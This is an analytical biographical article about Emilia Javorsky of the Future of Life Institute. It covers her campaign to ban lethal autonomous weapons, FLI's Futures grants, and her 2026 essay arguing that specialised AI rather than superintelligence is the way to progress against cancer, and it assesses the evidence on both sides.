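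In 2019 Javorsky and her co-authors wrote that it was "not too late to prevent autonomous weapons". She later published "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned" in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum with Russell, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, another FLI co-founder. The article appeared on June 16, 2021, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a notice from Russell's research center.

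The four wrote that "the red line of autonomous targeting of humans has now been crossed", as Tangermann reported in *Academics*. They called on states to stop using the weapons at once and to agree on a treaty. They also argued that autonomous weapons would inevitably become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker could deploy them in vast numbers without supervising them.

Their evidence for the red line was a March 2021 UN report on the civil war in Libya. In 2020 forces allied with the Libyan government had attacked retreating fighters and supply convoys. The UN's experts wrote that the attackers used piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that can steer itself using machine vision. They added that these systems could attack without a data connection to an operator.

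This is weaker evidence than the article suggested. The UN's experts described what the drones could do, but did not state that one had chosen and killed a person on its own. Missiles and howitzers were also used, so it is harder to attribute any death to a particular weapon. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that AI had selected targets, while Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, said that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported at the time that Ulrike Franke and Michael Horowitz also questioned the claim.

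Later statements support the doubters. In August 2026, the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", five years after Javorsky and her co-authors had written that the line had already been crossed. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts still knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the UN and the ICRC had not confirmed any use in battle. But activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few conflicts.

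The title of the 2021 article is easier to defend than its claim about Libya. Weapons that could attack without an operator existed, and the maker of the Kargu-2 advertised that it could attack both vehicles and people. But if armies were already using such weapons against people, the best time for a ban had passed, according to the reasoning in the 2019 editorial. Campaigners now had to argue that states could still stop the weapons before they became common.

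### The second *Slaughterbots* film

FLI made this argument to a wider public in a short film, "Slaughterbots – if human: kill()", released on November 30, 2021, according to Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots* (2021). It was a sequel to a 2017 film that Russell had helped make with FLI's money. The earlier film showed tiny drones killing members of Congress and students. After it premiered at the CCW, the Russian ambassador asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction that was 25 or 30 years away.

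The sequel shows militaries and other groups using such weapons against selected people, but ends with a way to avoid that future. Javorsky explained its aims and the policy behind it in an FLI interview alongside Tegmark and Russell. She also promoted it on the BBC programs Digital Planet and Click, around the time of Russell's BBC lecture on AI in warfare. Jones (2021), in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, reported that the sequel had received more than 10 million views in about three weeks, and repeated as fact that such weapons had been used on the battlefield.

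The way out shown in the film came from a proposal that the ICRC had presented to the CCW in August 2021. Rešlová reproduces its main points:

- States should ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- They should ban autonomous weapons that apply force directly to people.
- They should regulate all others, with limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off in time.

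The ICRC's proposals were narrower than the ban Javorsky had called for in 2019. Her definition would have covered the Harpy, an anti-radar drone, whereas the ICRC would allow such a drone under strict conditions. The ICRC said its proposals matched current military practice, since armies mostly used autonomous weapons against objects, away from civilians and under close supervision. That made the proposals easier for armies to accept and partly answered the objection that some automation is useful. FLI now takes a similar position, and would also ban weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control.

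The film publicized the proposal, but the CCW's group of experts ended its early December 2021 meeting without consensus. Russell wrote that the United States and Russia had together blocked any discussion of a binding treaty, and that the United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

### Vienna and the CCW talks

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one country can block a treaty. Supporters of new rules have therefore also met elsewhere, including at a conference that Austria hosted in Vienna in April 2024. The Future of Life Institute published a photograph of Javorsky "attending a panel" there, but it is unclear from the caption whether she spoke. She later moved to other work at FLI.

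The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch had pointed out in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft text did not ban weapons that target people. On November 21, member states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

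## Directing the Futures program, to 2026

Before she ran the Futures program, Javorsky was FLI's Director of Grants and Multistakeholder Engagements, according to an undated Long Now Boston biography. The biography mentions the 2020 sale of her supplement company, so she held the post at some point after the sale. FLI launched the Futures program in 2023, according to Jones (2024) in *Realising Aspirational Futures*. Javorsky was its director by about the start of November 2023. PicoBlog's copy of a newsletter about her Foresight Institute interview, *Emilia Javorsky, Future of Life Institute*, gives her that title and includes a notice for a November 5 deadline.

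The team is small. Future of Life Institute lists three people besides Javorsky, one of them a liaison to American religious groups.

### Grants on AI's benefits and on power

In February 2024 the program invited proposals on two topics, with grants of $15,000 each. For one, researchers had to choose a target from the United Nations' development goals on poverty, health, energy or climate, assess how AI had affected it so far, and predict whether AI would speed up progress by 2030, slow it down or make no difference. Jones wrote that promises to cure diseases and end poverty were helping to drive a race to build ever more powerful AI, but that it was unclear what kind of AI those benefits required.

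The other call was for designs of global institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Jones defined as AI that outperforms human experts across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The designs had to help keep the world stable with no AGI projects, a single global one, or several monitored ones.

The program received 130 entries from 39 countries. Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 winners, who shared $240,000. Ten studied the development goals, including two who worked on maternal mortality. The other six designed institutions, such as a global agency to manage AGI projects and a treaty against misaligned AGI. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists two of the resulting papers. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas examined the prospects for a framework convention on AI, and Haydn Belfield proposed four institutions, one modeled on the International Atomic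 Energy Agency.

When FLI announced the grants, Javorsky said that systems built for specific problems could already deliver most of AI's benefits in healthcare, education and clean energy. The grants funded research on that kind of question, so she had evidently reached this view before the grantees reported.

She also said that AI should not concentrate power "within a handful of billionaires". FLI offered much more money for work on that problem, up to $4 million. According to FLI's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, it funded 13 projects, ranging from technical work to investigative journalism. If it spent the full amount, the average grant was about $300,000, twenty times the size of the earlier ones. In the FLI podcast episode *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*, Javorsky discussed the funding call, open-source AI, the danger of a global monoculture and how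 to imagine a utopia.

FLI also supports storytelling about good futures. Its *Envisioning positive futures with technology* explains that technology has not yet solved the most pressing problems, and that hopeful stories can help people steer it toward solving them. One result was Tomorrow's AI, an interactive website released in August 2025.

### The future she hopes for

In *The Future of AI, Bioengineering, and Human Empathy*, an episode of a Foresight Institute podcast that collects positive visions of the future, Javorsky said she hoped people would work with AI to improve health, advance bioengineering and explore space. She cared less about how fast AI advanced than about whether it served human goals, and she wanted it to strengthen human relationships rather than replace them. To achieve this, she called for regulation grounded in practice and shaped by many different groups.

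She did this work because she thought reducing risk was not enough and people also needed a picture of what they were trying to achieve. Hardly anyone in AI would object to these hopes, but they don't specify which technologies society should build and which it should do without. She later answered that question for one disease. The American Civil Liberties Union also lists her as a commentary author.

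### The essay on AI and cancer

On March 16, 2026, Javorsky (2026) published *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, a long essay that draws on her medical career and her work on AI. In it, she responds to technology executives who promise that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, will cure cancer. One of her examples is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested in 2024 that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

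Javorsky wrote that she became interested in AI in 2017, when people in biosecurity, a field close to her public health work, were starting to think about AI's risks. The essay also draws on the death of her father from esophageal cancer while she was in medical school. About 20 percent of patients survived for five years at the time, and fourteen years later she found that the figure was 21.9 percent.

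She argued that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle to cures. She wrote that she had seen how a new therapy is developed, and that intelligence "was definitely not the bottleneck". Her injectable coolant fits this description, since the basic idea was simple but testing it in pigs and then in people took years.

Her statistical evidence is weaker. She wrote that the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, while cancer deaths and the number of new drugs hardly changed. The Center for Humane Technology later added a correction to its interview with her, because the 73-day figure comes from a 2011 paper that gives no method for it. The number of publications is also a poor measure of how well anyone understands disease.

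The results have also been better than she suggests. The age-adjusted American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, and the FDA approved roughly twice as many new drugs a year in the decade to 2024 as in the 2000s. Still, much of the fall in deaths came from people smoking less, which supports her view that progress often depends on something other than scientific brilliance.

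### Complexity and missing data

The more closely scientists have studied cancer, the more complicated it has turned out to be. Javorsky notes in *AI vs Cancer*, a summary of the essay, that a standard list of the disease's "hallmarks" grew from 6 in 2000 to more than 14 in 2022. Cells within a single tumor can carry different mutations, so a drug that kills some may spare others.

She therefore doubts that "cure" is the right word. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she said the realistic hope is personalized treatment that controls cancer for life. She added that medicine had never cured a complex chronic disease. That is an overstatement, because doctors can now cure hepatitis C and some leukemias, as the Center for Humane Technology pointed out in another correction.

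Javorsky accepts that AI can make rapid progress in mathematics and physics, where the rules are known, but she argues that biology has no such rules. She estimates that simulating one week of a human body would take the age of the universe, even with graphics processors covering the Earth. This rules out brute force, but useful predictions rarely need a complete simulation, and weather forecasters manage without tracking every molecule of air.

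AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had collected protein sequences and structures for decades, so it did not have to simulate how each protein folds. Javorsky takes this as evidence that data made the breakthrough possible. But the data had been there for years before anyone built a model good enough to exploit them, so better AI mattered too.

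Cancer research has nothing comparable to the Protein Data Bank. Javorsky pointed out that the United States lacks even a national collection of the genetic data and images that clinics already gather. Hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing. She also said that up to 70 percent of biomedical findings fail when other scientists repeat the work. A model trained on these records and findings would learn their errors too. She wants more projects like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about two decades, collecting detailed scans and measurements.

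### Mice, patients and time

Javorsky joked that this is the best time in history to be a mouse, since researchers can cure cancer in mice but more than 90 percent of those treatments fail in humans. AI can propose new molecules faster, but it can't produce more patients for clinical trials or more tumor samples.

Trials also take time that no computer can remove. A cancer trial may have to follow patients for five or six years. Optimists often cite the COVID-19 vaccine, which took less than a year. Javorsky answered that the vaccine built on more than ten years of earlier research, and that people fall ill within days of catching the virus, so researchers soon knew whether the vaccine worked.

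She sees another obstacle in the FDA's framework for judging drugs, which dates from 1962 and is based on average results. If a drug gives 30 percent of patients an extra year of life and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 3.6 months, which a trial could easily miss. A smaller trial would show the full benefit if doctors could pick out the right patients in advance. The FDA already allows such trials, but Javorsky complains that drug developers and regulators use them too little. In many cases, though, nobody knows how to identify those patients, a scientific problem that more capable AI might help solve.

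### Drugs that don't pay

Some treatments never reach patients because they would not make enough money. Javorsky's main example is antibiotics. Patients take them briefly, and doctors hold new ones in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant, which leaves little revenue to pay for trials.

She cites halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI in 2020. Patients still can't get it, and she blames the market rather than the science. However, the 2020 evidence came from laboratory cultures and mice, so halicin had not yet passed the stage where she says most drugs fail. Tanespimycin, a cancer drug, is the better example. In *F Cancer*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus quotes her account of the drug, which was hard to produce and had so little time left on its patent that further investment was difficult to justify.

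Javorsky applies the same reasoning to research money, comparing the $7.2 billion budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main American funder of basic cancer research, with the $540 billion she expected private investors to spend on the race to superintelligence in 2026. The institute's budget is 1.3 percent of that sum. But the comparison leaves out drug companies, and a single large one can spend more on research than the institute does. Much of the AI money also pays for data centers that serve other purposes, and investors who left AI would not necessarily put their money into cancer research. Her stronger point is that biotech companies were struggling to raise money while investors were investing heavily in AI.

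### The AI she would fund

*The Roadmap Forward*, the essay's plan for action, has three parts: funding AI tools that already help, investing in promising cancer research and removing ten obstacles to medical progress. Javorsky favors tools that experts build for a specific task with good data:

- **Early detection.** AI reads mammograms well because it can learn from many images that radiologists have already labeled. In the MASAI trial, software of this kind contributed to a 12 percent drop in cancers that appear between screenings, according to the notes to Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*.
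- **Drug development.** Models can design molecules and predict which ones will be toxic by comparing them with drugs whose effects are known.
- **Trials and surgery.** AI can help to run trials faster, and in the operating room it can help surgeons judge whether they have removed all of a tumor.
- **Manufacturing.** CAR T therapy, which engineers immune cells to attack a cancer, costs more than $400,000 per patient. Javorsky hopes that AI can make production cheaper. Her roadmap sets a target of $10,000 to $20,000 for a version that doctors would not have to make separately for each patient.

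Javorsky contrasts the people who build such tools with large technology companies, but her list of builders includes Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Nvidia. It also includes Recursion, a drug company that relies heavily on AI. In 2024, Recursion reported that its drug for a neurovascular condition was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Specialized AI has not yet succeeded in the most important trials, so its record can't settle the argument against superintelligence.

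### The case for more capable AI

Marcus agreed with Javorsky about incentives but thought she underrated how much better AI itself needs to become. He quoted David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who had said that AI models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because they learn from human language. Angelo (2026) reported the remark in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*. If Ricks was right, AI's lack of the relevant kind of intelligence is one of the obstacles after all. But he was judging the models of early 2026, so his remark is little evidence about later ones.

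In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, the physician-scientist Anna Greka argues that drug development often fails because researchers don't know which part of a diseased cell to target. She proposes looking for mechanisms that several diseases share, and using the resulting data to train AI that predicts how human cells respond to the causes of disease.

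Better predictions could help a great deal even if no trial became faster. Suppose 10 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials work. An AI system that screened out half of the 90 failures beforehand, without losing any good drugs, would leave 10 successes among 55 candidates, or about 18 percent. With enough candidates, the same number of trials would yield almost twice as many useful drugs. This largely answers Javorsky's point that patients are scarce, and makes the high failure rate in humans a reason to want better AI.

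The same reply only partly answers her argument about time. AI might find a marker in the blood that shows early whether a treatment is working, so later trials could end sooner. Javorsky calls finding such a marker the most valuable technical problem in medicine. But she notes that researchers would have to follow the disease through at least one full cycle to confirm the marker is reliable.

The usual answer is that superintelligence would overcome such limits too. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* considers the argument that billions of superintelligent systems and robot laboratories would design better experiments and need fewer measurements. The article grants that such AI could improve every researcher's work but rejects the idea that it could simulate the course of a disease. Robot laboratories would ease the shortage of data from cells, but they would do less about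 the shortage of data from people, who would still age and respond to treatment at their own pace.

More intelligence would help least with the incentive problem Javorsky describes. Modern hepatitis C drugs, for example, cure about 95 percent of the patients who take them, yet two thirds of patients don't get proper treatment, according to the notes to Demsas's article. AI could still help indirectly. In her own roadmap, Javorsky expects it to make trials cheaper, which would make some drugs that now lose money worth developing.

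Demsas became cautiously optimistic after reporting on AI in science. She put much of her hope in pattern recognition and earlier diagnosis, which is close to what Javorsky wants. Demsas's colleague Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform the world, was more doubtful about cancer. She argued that language models do best on tasks where someone can check the answer, and that curing cancer involves many tasks whose answers nobody can check.

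These arguments suggest that more capable AI would probably speed up cures, but by less than Amodei predicts. They don't show that the AI has to be superintelligent. Greka's proposal, for instance, depends on a model trained for a particular problem.

### Superintelligence and a pause

FLI is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. In her interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky opposed the race to superintelligence but did not call for a pause. She rejected what she called a "false choice" between giving up cancer cures and accepting mass unemployment or human extinction. She said specialized tools and a reformed health system could bring the cures without the "systemic risks".

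Such tools have dangers too, since a model that predicts which molecules are toxic could also help someone design a poison. But they don't carry the risk of people losing control to a system more capable than themselves.

Her argument affects the case for a pause. If superintelligence would do little for patients, few people would die because of a delay, but even a modest benefit could save many lives. Cancer kills more than 600,000 Americans a year, so preventing 5 percent of those deaths would save about 30,000 people a year. Someone who expects that much could still support a pause, but only if the reduction in risk, or the treatments that other AI could deliver in the meantime, outweighed the lives lost to the delay.
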